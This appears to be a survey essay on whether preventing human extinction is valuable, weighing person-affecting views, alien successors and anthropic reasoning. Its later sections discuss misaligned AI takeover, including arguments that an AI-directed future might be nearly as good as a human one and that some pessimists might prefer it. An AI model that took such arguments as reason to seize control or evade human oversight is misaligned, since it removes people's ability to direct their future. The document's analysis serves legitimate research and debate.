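Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and on a strict person-affecting view those deaths are nearly all that matters. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculated the value of preventing extinction on that view. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. That leaves an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life in total.

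Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, which is 1 in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion a year would reduce this risk by 1% of its size, so one year's spending lowers that year's risk by one in a million. With 247 billion years of life at stake, this saves 247,000 years of life in expectation, at about $4,000 each.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Lewis replaced some of them with ranges. The expected saving rose to about 330,000 years of life, and the cost per year of life ran from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 years gives only about $3,000 per year. The mean is higher because cases in which the money achieves very little have a very high cost per year and pull up the average. Someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible in expectation should use the $3,000 figure, so Lewis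 understated his own case.

Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is a good buy even on a person-affecting view. He thought it better than extra health spending in rich countries, but probably not the best option, because the most effective global health programmes save a year of life for less money. A critic in the comments made the same objection and added that $9,600 (a slight misquotation) could spare more than 100,000 animals from factory farms. Lewis replied that he had never called the work highly effective, and that he wanted to correct the belief that it is worthless to anyone who rejects the total view.

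The ranking depends heavily on the assumed risk. Another commenter supposed that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would reduce this chance from 10% to 9.9%. That would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each, compared with at least $3,000 each for a leading malaria charity. Commenters also pointed out that the same work would prevent disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, and one thought that including these might increase the benefit tenfold.

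The value of preventing extinction also depends on what makes death bad. Lewis counted every lost year equally. Some philosophers instead think that a future year matters less to a person the weaker their psychological connection to the self who would live it. This reduces the value of saving babies and of years in the distant future. Epicureans deny that death is bad for the person who dies, so they would want to prevent a painful catastrophe but not a painless one.

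#### What governments could justify

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applied the same idea to public policy. They started from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. An average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore about 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1%, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

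Shulman and Thornley argued that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, justifies far more spending on prevention even if future generations count for nothing. They thought governments should rely on this argument because many voters do not accept the premise that failing to create future people would be a great moral loss. Taken literally, that premise would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk. In their calculation, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people is more than half as bad as extinction. But someone who values a long, good future would think it far less bad than extinction, provided that humanity recovered.

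But counting only people alive now doesn't always favour caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive will die anyway, and such an AI might greatly extend their lives. If people have 40 years left on average, and a safe AI would give them 1,000, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone at once is below 96%. Making the AI safer is still valuable on this view, but people will die waiting if the delay is long. Accepting the risk of a pandemic brings no comparable benefit.

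#### When future suffering counts as well

The value of saving people alive today doesn't depend on the sign of *F*, but future suffering may outweigh it for someone who counts both. Many people who hold person-affecting views think that creating a happy life is neutral and creating a miserable one is bad. If Earth has 10¹⁶ future lives of a century each, as in Bostrom's figure, and one in a million is miserable, that makes 10¹² years of misery, about four times the 247 billion years of life that people alive in 2018 stood to lose. Several commenters on Lewis's post concluded that such a view, applied consistently, would favour extinction.

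Someone convinced that the future is bad can avoid this conclusion by setting the far future aside, as in bracketing, or by denying that morality consists only of adding up consequences. Gloor took the second course. He thought that morality includes both concern for suffering and duties to other people, which require respecting what they want from their lives. Most people want humanity to continue, so Gloor thought that preventing extinction could be part of a fair compromise between people with different values. Under this compromise, those who want humanity to survive would also help make the worst futures less likely.

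## 2018 to 2025: what the universe would hold if humanity were gone

Someone who expects a bad future may still want to prevent extinction if something worse would replace humanity. The sign of *F* can settle the matter only if the universe would otherwise stay empty, so that *c* is zero.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered two ways the universe might not be empty without humanity. Others might settle space instead, or space might already contain suffering that humanity's descendants could relieve. They thought both possibilities mattered most to people who are pessimistic about the human future.

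### Who might settle space instead

Most catastrophes that killed every human would leave other life on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list some cosmic disasters, certain forms of nanotechnology and misaligned AI as exceptions. Another animal species might then develop a technological civilisation. Bostrom had thought this far from certain, but Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, was more hopeful. The Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and if evolution tends to produce greater intelligence, human extinction might only delay the settlement of space.

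The delay would only slightly reduce the space a new species could reach. Galaxies gradually move out of reach because the universe is expanding. Finnveden (2019) calculated in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* that a civilisation starting ten billion years from now could reach only 15% of the space that humans could reach if they started today. If the reachable space shrinks by a constant percentage each year, a new species that needed 100 million years to evolve would lose about 2% of it. Aliens might arrive billions of years later, and would then lose much more.

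Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected any successor to be worse than humanity. They assumed that what people would value after long reflection depends partly on human culture and brain structure, so it should overlap more with the values of humanity's descendants than with those of another species. Several readers of a draft disagreed because they imagined their considered values would not depend on anything specifically human. Humans might also have particular weaknesses. Intelligent ants, for instance, might coordinate better and be less likely to lose control of AI, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought arguments this specific were probably not robust.

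DiGiovanni doubted that anyone could say much about whether other intelligent species would share humans' moral concern for others, because the evidence comes from a single species. People have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other humans and to some animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression among primates. Concern for strangers may be a by-product of cooperation, in which case other intelligent species would probably develop it too, or it may be an accident of certain human cultures.

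### If human settlement is bad

In 2021 DiGiovanni worked out how bad the alternative would have to be. Let human settlement of space have a value of −1. If humanity dies out, others settle with probability *p*, and their settlement is *x* times as bad as humanity's, so *c* = −*p* × *x*. If the saved world goes on to settle space and the work has no side effects,

gain ÷ d = s − c = −1 + p × x.

This is positive only if *x* > 1/*p*. If *p* is 0.3, preventing extinction is good only if the others' settlement would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as humanity's. If it would be twice as bad, the result is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so preventing extinction is still harmful, but less than half as harmful as it would be in an otherwise empty universe. If it would be five times as bad, the result is +0.5, so preventing extinction is good.

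DiGiovanni added that later settlers would reach less space. If they reached half as much, their settlement would have to be 6.7 times as bad per galaxy. Even without this correction, he did not think the evidence showed that *x* exceeds 1/*p*, and he noted that Brauner and Grosse-Holz had not claimed that it does.

Their model shows that the condition is hard to meet. It separates the good that a civilisation creates from the bad, and assumes that a non-human civilisation would have a worse ratio of good to bad than a human one and create no more of the two combined. Suppose human settlement would create 40 units of good and 60 of bad, for a net value of −20. A non-human civilisation could at worst create 100 units of bad and no good, which is five times as bad. With *p* at 0.3 and the same total of 100 units, preventing extinction would be worthwhile only if the non-human civilisation created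 fewer than about 17 units of good and more than 83 of bad.

For a deeper pessimist, the condition may be impossible to meet. If human settlement would create 10 units of good and 90 of bad, its net value is −80, and the worst possible successor is only 1.25 times as bad. Even with that successor, preventing extinction is harmful unless *p* is above 0.8. The prospect of successors can therefore change a mild pessimist's conclusion much more easily than a deeper pessimist's.

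### If human settlement is good

The same calculation works for an optimist. Let human settlement be worth +1 and settlement by others be worth *y*, which may be positive or negative. Then

gain ÷ d = 1 − p × y,

and preventing extinction is harmful only if *y* is greater than 1/*p*. With *p* at 0.3, the others' settlement would have to be more than 3.3 times as good as humanity's. If it is equally good, preventing extinction keeps 70% of its value. If it does as much harm as human settlement does good, preventing extinction is worth 1.3 times as much as it would be with an empty universe.

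Optimists and pessimists have the same threshold, but the usual belief that humans are better than the alternatives affects them differently. It makes pessimists less opposed to preventing extinction. Optimists already favour preventing it, and should favour it less if the successors would be good but worse than humans, or more if the successors would be bad. If the successors would be exactly as good or bad as humans, the gain from preventing extinction is (1 − *p*) × *s*. This is smaller in size than the gain with an empty universe but has the same sign, unless *p* is 1, when it is zero.

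Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that someone evenly split between optimism and pessimism should value preventing extinction more after considering successors. Suppose such a person thinks human settlement is equally likely to create 60 units of good and 40 of bad, or 40 of good and 60 of bad, so *F* is zero. Suppose also that successors would create the same total, but their ratio of good to bad would be 80% of the human ratio. Their settlement would be worth about +9 in the first case and −30 in the second. With *p* at 0.3, preventing extinction is worth about +17 in the first case and −11 in the second. The average is about +3, so preventing extinction is good in expectation even though human settlement has an expected value of zero.

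This assumes, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz stated openly, that optimists and pessimists rank possible futures in the same order and disagree only about which ones are better than nothing. Someone who cares only about suffering might rank them differently. For example, an optimist would see a civilisation of indifferent machines that created few minds of any kind as a great waste, while a pessimist would see it as a relief.

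### How much space others would take

*p* depends on how common civilisations are, and nobody has seen a sign of one beyond Earth. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this should not be surprising, because estimates of how often life and intelligence arise are so uncertain that they leave a large probability of little or no alien life, even with optimistic inputs. On this view, aliens are not very likely to take humanity's place.

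Finnveden reached a very different answer by asking what people should infer from their own existence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should reason as if they had been picked at random from all possible observers. A hypothesis then gains weight in proportion to the number of observers in their situation that it implies.

Finnveden's simplest example uses the roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe. If one civilisation appears for every 10¹⁰ stars, there should be about 10¹² civilisations, and some would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way already. If one appears for every 10²⁰ stars, there should be about 100, and it is less surprising that none has arrived. If one appears for every 10³⁰ stars, humanity is almost certainly alone. A very large universe would contain 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations like ours at a rate of one per 10²⁰ stars as at one per 10³⁰, so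 the self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the higher rate. The example therefore implies that civilisations are about as common as they can be without having already reached us.

The full model replaced these three cases with a continuous range. Finnveden estimated that there have been about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets whose inhabitants could have reached the Milky Way by now, travelling at 80% of the speed of light. None seems to have done so. Combined with the self-indication assumption, this gave a median chance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ that any given Earth-like planet produces a civilisation that spreads between galaxies. At that rate, the expected number of earlier civilisations able to reach us is about 0.7, so it is not surprising that we see none.

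Finnveden then simulated a region of about 400 billion galaxies, represented by 100,000 points, from the Big Bang until 60 billion years after it. Civilisations appeared at random, spread outwards and kept every galaxy they reached first. On average, other civilisations reached 95% of the space accessible to humans before humans would have. Of the remaining 5%, other civilisations would eventually settle 64% if humanity did not, and 36% would stay empty. Finnveden's summary gives these as 70% and 30%.

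Only the last two figures affect the comparison. Others hold the 95% whether or not humanity survives, so it contributes equally to *s* and *c* and cancels out, provided that humans do not trade with them, fight them or otherwise change what they do. Finnveden thought such conflict could be very bad and cooperation valuable. The share of humans' space that others would otherwise take serves as *p*. If that share is 70%, a pessimist needs the others to be more than about 1.4 times as bad as humans, which is Finnveden's threshold. The unrounded share of 64% raises the threshold to about 1.6. Both are much easier to meet than the 3.3 that follows from a *p* of 0.3.

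Changing the assumptions about planets, travel and how long civilisations take to appear moved the share between roughly 50% and 80%. In the comments, Finnveden gave a wider range of 30% to 95%. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the self-indication assumption is wrong, which would change the share much more.

Tristan Cook built a more detailed model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). "Grabby" civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they occupy. Cook considered how to act as well as what to believe. In a large enough universe, a person has exact copies who make the same choices, and under some decision theories the person should choose on behalf of all of them. Someone who follows such a theory and wants the greatest total welfare should give most weight to universes with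 many civilisations, because their choice is repeated most often there. Under Cook's central assumptions, they should give only 0.2% weight to humanity being alone in the observable universe, while someone who wants the highest average welfare should give it 89%. So two people who accept the same astronomical evidence may need to act on opposite assumptions about aliens because their moral views differ.

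### Riché's two hypotheses

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, used these models to question how much priority preventing extinction should have. The series separates two claims. The *Civ-Saturation Hypothesis* is that if humanity never settles space, other spacefaring civilisations will take most of the resources its descendants would have used. The *Civ-Similarity Hypothesis* is that those civilisations would create about as much value from each unit of resources as humanity's descendants would. If both are true, humanity's survival makes little difference to how much value the universe contains, though improving what humans do with their share still matters.

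Riché's best guess was that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of humanity's resources. The figure comes from a graph in Cook's report of how much would be lost if humanity never settled space. Riché estimated the loss at about 18% by eye and about 16% by measuring the areas in pixels, then subtracted the 16% from 100%. A more cautious estimate of 64% comes directly from Finnveden. If both hypotheses hold and the share is 84%, the gain from preventing extinction is 0.16 × *s* per unit of probability, which for an optimist is less than a sixth of the gain in an empty universe.

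The figure depends heavily on evidential decision theory, which counts what an act is evidence of as well as what it causes. Riché used a weak version in which people count only the choices of their exact copies. Under causal decision theory, the estimate falls below 50% on Cook's starting assumptions and below 1% on Finnveden's, and Riché accepts that the saturation hypothesis is then mostly wrong. Someone who adopts the self-indication assumption as a rule about what to believe would still get about 90% from Cook's model, without appealing to copies. But someone who rejects both evidential decision theory and the self-indication assumption has little reason to think others would take most of the space.

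Stars would burn out before later settlers reached them, and a rough allowance for this lowers the estimate from 84% to 79%. The estimate also leaves out the chance that a new species from Earth settles space. Including that chance would raise the estimate under either decision theory.

#### Objections

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found the saturation hypothesis plausible but rejected the similarity hypothesis. The critic argued that people alive now have some control over what humans do later but none over aliens, so they can steer the human future towards the best outcomes, which may be far better than middling ones. Riché replied that the similarity hypothesis is about the average value of each kind of civilisation, not how much anyone can change it, and that people know too little to say that the averages differ. The critic denied having misunderstood the hypothesis.

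The objection is partly right. If people who share your values will influence the human future, its expected value by your standards should already include their efforts. But aliens may also have reformers who try to steer their own civilisations well. Humans' ability to steer their future is a reason to favour them if your values are specific to humanity, but a much weaker reason if most thoughtful beings would converge on those values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagreed with readers of their draft on this point.

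An astrobiologist commented that aliens might behave intelligently without being conscious. If so, nothing would be good or bad for them, and galaxies they settled would be worth about as much as empty ones. The astrobiologist also thought the subject too speculative to guide donations. Riché answered that more uncertainty strengthens both hypotheses. Greater uncertainty about how common civilisations are gives more probability to crowded universes, where a person's copies are concentrated, and people who know less about other civilisations have less reason to think humans are special.

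That reply treats ignorance as a reason to assume equality. Another commenter concluded, as DiGiovanni's work on cluelessness would suggest, that if the guesses about aliens are arbitrary, nobody can say whether reducing extinction risk is good or bad for total welfare. Even a small difference in quality would matter. If others recover 84% of the resources and use them about 19% better than humans would, preventing extinction is worthless to an optimist.

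Evidential reasoning also creates a difficulty for the 84% figure. Riché points out that if our choices are evidence about what other civilisations do, working on survival could have enormous value even if humanity dies out. By the same reasoning, neglecting extinction risk would be evidence that other civilisations neglect it too, which would leave fewer of them to recover anything. Exact copies of our civilisation do not raise this problem, because they would be much too far away to settle the same galaxies. The problem is serious if our choices are also correlated with those of less similar civilisations, which Riché considers likely.

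### Suffering that already exists

Even if nobody replaced humanity, the universe might contain beings in need of help. Their suffering lowers the value of survival and extinction equally, but people can relieve it only if humanity survives, so the relief adds to *s* − *c*. For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, this relief may be the main benefit of humanity's survival.

If most wild animals on Earth have bad lives that only humans could ever improve, human extinction would leave them to suffer for as long as the planet stays habitable. DiGiovanni considered this one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to prevent extinction, but doubted that people would intervene. Many environmentalists would resist any large attempt to change nature, and even many vegans object to the idea.

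Humans might also spread wildlife. DiGiovanni supposed a one-in-a-million chance that they would fill a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or simulate the equivalent. In expectation, this adds one Earth's worth of wild animals, enough to cancel the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering on Earth. He added that people might build AI systems that cannot suffer and leave them to help the animals, so humans might not need to stay to do it.

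Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that the largest opportunities might be ones nobody has yet imagined. Future people might discover alien life in need of help, or conclude that even basic physical processes can feel something. The pair guessed that there is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings that matter morally. In that case, altruists would spend a quarter of their resources relieving existing suffering. Using their assumption that future agents will spend 40 times as much on good aims as on opposite ones, they compared two shares of this spending:

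- About 2.5% would create new suffering.
- About 20% × 25% × 97.5% ≈ 5% would relieve existing suffering.

By this estimate, humanity would relieve twice as much suffering as it deliberately created. The pair called this an upper bound, since altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

At DiGiovanni's ratio of 10 to 1, about 10% of the spending creates suffering and only 4.5% relieves it, so the conclusion reverses. The two shares are equal at 21 to 1, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell which side of that the true ratio falls on. The estimate also assumes that selfish spending does no net harm to the beings already out there, which looks generous given factory farming.

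Tomasik suspected that even if future people came to care about feelings in basic physics, they would try to make physical processes more vivid instead of reducing the suffering in them. Whether existing suffering is a reason to save humanity therefore depends on what future people would count as help.

### Which world humanity's survival would preclude

A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* asked Trammell a companion question: which world is precluded? Preventing a catastrophe also prevents whatever would have followed it, which depends on the catastrophe. A disaster that destroyed the planet would leave only aliens to settle space. A pandemic that killed only humans would also leave apes, other mammals and hundreds of millions of years in which something else might evolve.

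Suppose a new species has a 40% chance of settling space after such a pandemic, if aliens don't settle it first. The table gives the value of preventing each disaster, per unit of probability, with and without aliens who would take 64% of the space. The optimist values settlement by anyone at +1. The pessimist values human settlement at −1 and settlement by others at −3.

| Disaster prevented | Share of space that others would settle | Gain for the optimist | Gain for the pessimist |
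|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed planet, no aliens | 0% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Human-only pandemic, no aliens | 40% | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Destroyed planet, with aliens | 64% | +0.36 | +0.92 |
| Human-only pandemic, with aliens | 78% | +0.22 | +1.35 |

The optimist would rather prevent the destruction of the planet, because the pandemic leaves a better chance that someone else will do well. The pessimist would rather prevent the pandemic, because it leaves a better chance that someone else will do worse. If there are no aliens, the pessimist should even welcome the destruction of the planet while opposing the pandemic. These preferences depend only on *c*, because every saved world in the table has the same value.

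The contrast is stronger for people who think wild animals' lives are mostly bad. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that on this view the end of all life on Earth could be good if present conditions would otherwise continue. But the end of humanity alone would be bad if only humans could have stopped the animals' suffering.

To estimate *c*, people need to know which species or machines would remain after a catastrophe and how long they would have. Whether the catastrophe is natural or human-made is only a rough guide to either. An asteroid could kill every human without sterilising the planet, and the aftermath may then be more like that of a pandemic than that of a destroyed Earth. A misaligned AI could itself settle space, which would bring *p* close to 1.

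## 2018 to 2026: what is lost if AI takes humanity's place

If an asteroid killed everyone, space would stay empty unless another civilization settled it. An AI able to overpower humanity would already have advanced technology, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that a misaligned one would probably settle space itself. The choice is then between a future that people direct and one that AI directs, since an empty universe is unlikely.

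Let *p* be the chance that other settlers would spread through space if humans went extinct. A pessimist about the human future should prevent extinction only if those settlers would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as humans. With an AI takeover, *p* is close to 1, so the AI-directed future only has to be slightly worse than the human one to justify prevention. It is not quite 1 because an AI might be able to destroy civilisation but not to manage without it. If *p* is 0.95, the threshold is about 1.05. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that even the most sceptical outlook they could construct would probably favour preventing a misaligned AI.

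The table uses invented numbers to show the gain from preventing a takeover, per unit of probability. The gain is the difference in value between the two futures, leaving out the interests of people alive at the time.

| AI-directed future | Value | Gain if the human future is worth +10 | Gain if it is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast numbers of suffering workers | −20 | +30 | +10 |
| Slightly less suffering than in a bad human future | −9 | +19 | −1 |
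| Almost nothing that can feel | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| A quarter as good as a good human future | +2.5 | +7.5 | −12.5 |
| Better than a good human future | +12 | −2 | −22 |

The optimist should want to prevent the takeover in every row except the last, and the pessimist only in the top row. The pessimist may therefore agree with the optimist, but only if they expect AI to do worse than people. If they expect AI to fill the universe with unfeeling machinery, they should prefer that future to the human one.

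### Takeover with and without extinction

An AI could take control without killing everyone, perhaps leaving people on Earth and using the rest of the universe for its own ends. On the total view, this would be only slightly better than extinction, because people would be confined to one of the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's estimate. On a person-affecting view, it would be far better than extinction, because billions of people would survive.

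An AI could also kill everyone and carry on as a form of intelligent life from Earth. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. The organisers defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth. In the *Discussion Thread*, one participant concluded that AI is mostly not an extinction risk, because they expected most existential catastrophes from AI to leave humans alive and many of the rest to leave behind an AI that could go out and act in the universe. Another thought the definition strayed so far from the ordinary meaning of extinction that they ignored it when they voted.

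An organiser then suggested counting a takeover as extinction only if the surviving AI was not conscious or morally valuable. Someone objected that people who disagree about what is valuable would also disagree about whether an extinction had happened, and asked how to classify an AI with a small amount of moral value in one of its components.

Two people who agree about the value of every outcome could still disagree about whether reducing extinction risk is good, if only one of them counts an AI takeover as extinction. Suppose a human-directed future is worth −2, an AI-directed future −6, and an empty universe 0. Preventing a takeover, so that humans direct the future instead, gains 4. If a takeover counts as extinction, reducing this extinction risk is good. If the AI counts as a survivor, preventing a takeover still gains 4, but it counts as improving the future. Extinction then means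 the end of all intelligent life from Earth, which we can suppose would leave the universe empty. Preventing that is bad if the two futures are equally likely, because the average surviving future is worth −4.

### Would anything in an AI-directed future matter?

The usual example of a worthless future is one in which an AI turns everything within reach into paperclips. A reader commenting on Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) traced the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of intelligence as skill at achieving goals. On this view, humans happen to value consciousness, joy and friendship, but a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without any of them.

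Tomasik gave a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. An AI might need intelligent robots to set up factories on unfamiliar planets, but once the factories were running, simple machines could repeat the same steps forever. He quoted Schneider's suggestion that consciousness is associated with new tasks that demand attention, so an AI that had already mastered everything might have little need for consciousness. Tomasik still expected the AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing to research and strategy, including how to respond to an alien invasion. He noted that the argument fails if the AI's goal is itself complicated.

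Barnett answered that consciousness is probably not so rare. Many people think that both humans and octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness has evolved more than once, it may arise in most sufficiently complex minds, including artificial ones. A conscious AI might also get satisfaction from a goal that seems pointless to people, and Barnett saw no great moral difference between wanting a paperclip and wanting a luxury watch.

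But a future needs more than a conscious ruler to be worth much. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it would do good things with the universe. A conscious AI that covered a galaxy in paperclips might enjoy doing it, but the galaxy would still contain one satisfied mind where there could have been trillions. Barnett's argument about octopuses is a good reason to doubt that the value would be exactly zero, but it gives little idea of how large that value would be.

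### Digital minds used as tools

The AI-directed future could also be much worse than nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that a misaligned AI might create many digital minds because they were useful, and would probably not care how those minds felt if its values had nothing to do with human ones. They thought that settlement inspired by human values would be better on nearly all moral views, and that this gave pessimists in particular an extra reason to work on *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

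Tomasik suggested that a robot that avoids danger by methods similar to an animal's might feel something like fear or stress. He thought the AI could switch off a robot's response to physical damage to make it more useful in battle, but that the robot might still be distressed at failing in its task. One of Barnett's readers doubted that pain would be much use to a mind able to foresee the consequences of its actions, but thought fear and stress might be useful.

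People would probably use digital minds as workers too. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep those systems aligned without mistreating them. The suffering of digital workers is therefore a reason to prevent a takeover only to the extent that people would treat them better than an AI would.

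Tomasik thought that a human-directed future could also contain vastly more sentience than a universe of paperclip factories, because people like novelty and company, and he was not sure that the extra minds would be spared extreme suffering. DiGiovanni concluded in 2021, very tentatively, that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* reports that Tomasik puts a 52% probability on human-controlled AI leading to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI. If the difference in suffering is equally large whichever turns out to be better, human control reduces expected suffering by only 0.52 − 0.48 = 4% of that difference.

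Vinding found no consensus on the question, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim about nearly all moral views looks too strong. The claim is plausible for views that value happiness, because a human-directed future is more likely to contain people who try to create happiness. For someone who cares only about suffering, an AI takeover could be better or worse than human control, and the evidence doesn't strongly favour either.

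### Could a misaligned AI be a good successor?

Christiano guessed that a misaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value that people would lose by failing to align it. He was very unsure and said that more thought could change the figure to zero or to above 90%. If the figure is 25%, preventing a takeover is worth three-quarters as much as it would be if the AI's future were worthless.

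Christiano's test for a good successor was stricter. He would have to prefer handing it control to taking a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth zero, the successor's future must be worth at least 90% of what people would achieve with aligned AI. He thought some misaligned AIs might pass, such as a civilisation that had evolved inside a simulation much as humans evolved on Earth. But he rejected the common comparison between AIs and children, whom people are happy to see go their own way. He thought it just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit.

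Christiano would have preferred an aligned AI even to a good successor, because of its option value. People who keep control can hand it over later if they decide the machines deserve it, but they probably cannot take it back. One of Barnett's readers made the same point. Barnett replied that delay preserves options only for people who think human values are special, since each generation dies and another with different values replaces it anyway.

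#### Barnett's case for near neutrality

Barnett argued that on the total view, alignment is "plausibly approximately neutral". Only the amount of welfare matters on that view, and AIs could have welfare whether or not their goals matched human ones. He also expected misaligned AIs to absorb many human moral concepts, because developers train them on large amounts of human writing.

He also did not think people would use the universe to create as much happiness as possible. Few people are utilitarians, and when people bring other conscious beings into existence, they most often do so for some other purpose, such as food. Many people would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with computers full of happy minds. In the comments, Barnett added that alignment might produce a small number of very rich humans, while a takeover might produce a far larger population of AIs who each consumed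 less. He still thought alignment was clearly valuable to people alive today and to anyone who wants the human species to continue.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied that Barnett had focused on the wrong part of the economy. Minds created to have good lives could contain far more value per unit of computing than minds built for work. The comparison therefore depends on how much people and AIs would each spend on creating good lives. If such spending produces 1,000 times as much welfare as any other use of resources, and takes up 5% of resources under humans and 1% under AI, the AI-directed future is worth about a fifth as much as the human one. If every use of resources produces the same welfare, the two futures are equally good.

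Barnett objected that an AI's happiness counts just as much if the AI creates it for selfish reasons. Greenblatt answered that selfish rulers have no reason to create many other happy beings, so they would create far fewer than a galaxy could support. He also expected thoughtful humans to converge on values close to his own, and expected less such convergence from AIs that had seized power.

In a toy model by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, there are a million possible values, and Shah holds one of them. Humanity holds a thousand, including his, and weights them equally, so his value has a weight of 1/1,000 in a human-directed future. A misaligned AI draws its values at random from the same million. If it holds *S* of them, the chance that his is included is *S*/1,000,000, and its weight if included is 1/*S*. Its expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000, a thousandth of its weight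 under humans.

Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make Shah fear the next generation, since utilitarianism had almost no cultural influence 500 years ago. Shah agreed that descendants devoted to war and slavery would be bad, but he expected to have more in common with future humans than with AIs.

This result depends on the assumption that the AI's values are drawn at random. If there is a 50% chance that training on human writing gives the AI humanity's thousand values, the expected weight rises to about 1/2,000, and the human advantage shrinks from a thousandfold to twofold. Barnett is right that values learned from human writing should not be random. But his argument requires them to be at least as good as human values on average, and their resemblance to human values does not show that they are. On the total view, the arguments favour human control, though nobody has been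 able to estimate the margin with confidence.

### Why preventing a takeover might be worth three times as much

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum used Finnveden's figures to compare AI takeover with other ways of dying out. If human settlement is worth 1 and aliens would take a share *p* of the space and make it worth *y*, an ordinary extinction loses 1 − *p* × *y*, as before. If a misaligned AI takes all of the space and its future is worth *m*, a takeover loses 1 − *m*. A reduction in the risk of takeover is therefore worth

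**(1 − m) / (1 − p × y)**

times as much as an equal reduction in the risk of extinction by other means. The comment assumed that aliens are as good as humans (*y* = 1), that the AI's future is no better than an empty universe (*m* = 0), and that *p* is 70%. The ratio is then 1 / 0.3, or a little over three.

| Assumptions | Ratio |
|---|---|
| As in the comment | 3.3 |
| Aliens half as good as humans | 1.5 |
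| AI's future a quarter as good as humanity's | 2.5 |
| AI's future worth −0.5 | 5 |
| Aliens take only 30% of the space | 1.4 |
| No aliens | 1 |

The threefold figure therefore depends on aliens being both common and good. It also depends on whoever reaches a region of space first being able to keep it, which is an explicit assumption in the comment. If aliens could take space from the AI, an AI takeover would cause a smaller loss. The ratio compares equal changes in probability, so it doesn't show which risk is easier to reduce.

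For a pessimist, the same ratio can support the opposite conclusion. If settlement by humans or aliens is worth −1 and the AI's future is worth 0, preventing a takeover loses 1 and preventing an ordinary extinction loses 0.3. The takeover still matters about three times as much, but the pessimist now has reason not to prevent it.

Riché pointed out in 2025 that an AI that created nothing of value would do great harm in a universe with many alien civilizations, because it would take resources that aliens might have used well. He suggested that some safety work should aim to keep a misaligned AI from settling space, in case alignment fails. In the comment's example, an AI that killed all humans but stayed on Earth would leave 70% of the value to the aliens. If there were no aliens, keeping a worthless AI on Earth would achieve nothing.

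### Takeover by a small group of people

Preventing an AI takeover does not guarantee that humanity as a whole will direct the future, because a few people could use obedient AI systems to seize power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, January 2025), Tom Davidson leaned towards thinking that this would be worse than an AI takeover.

Davidson thought future AIs would, on average, live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward kindness and honesty and can monitor AIs far more closely than society monitors people. But the comparison is between an AI and a person who have both seized power, and neither is likely to be typical.

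Selection of this kind can reverse the ranking. Suppose moral quality follows a bell curve, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30 for AIs, and an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 for humans. If only those scoring below 20 would seize power, the AIs that would do so average about 6 and the humans about 14. These AIs are worse than their human counterparts, even though AIs are better overall, because moral quality varies more among AIs.

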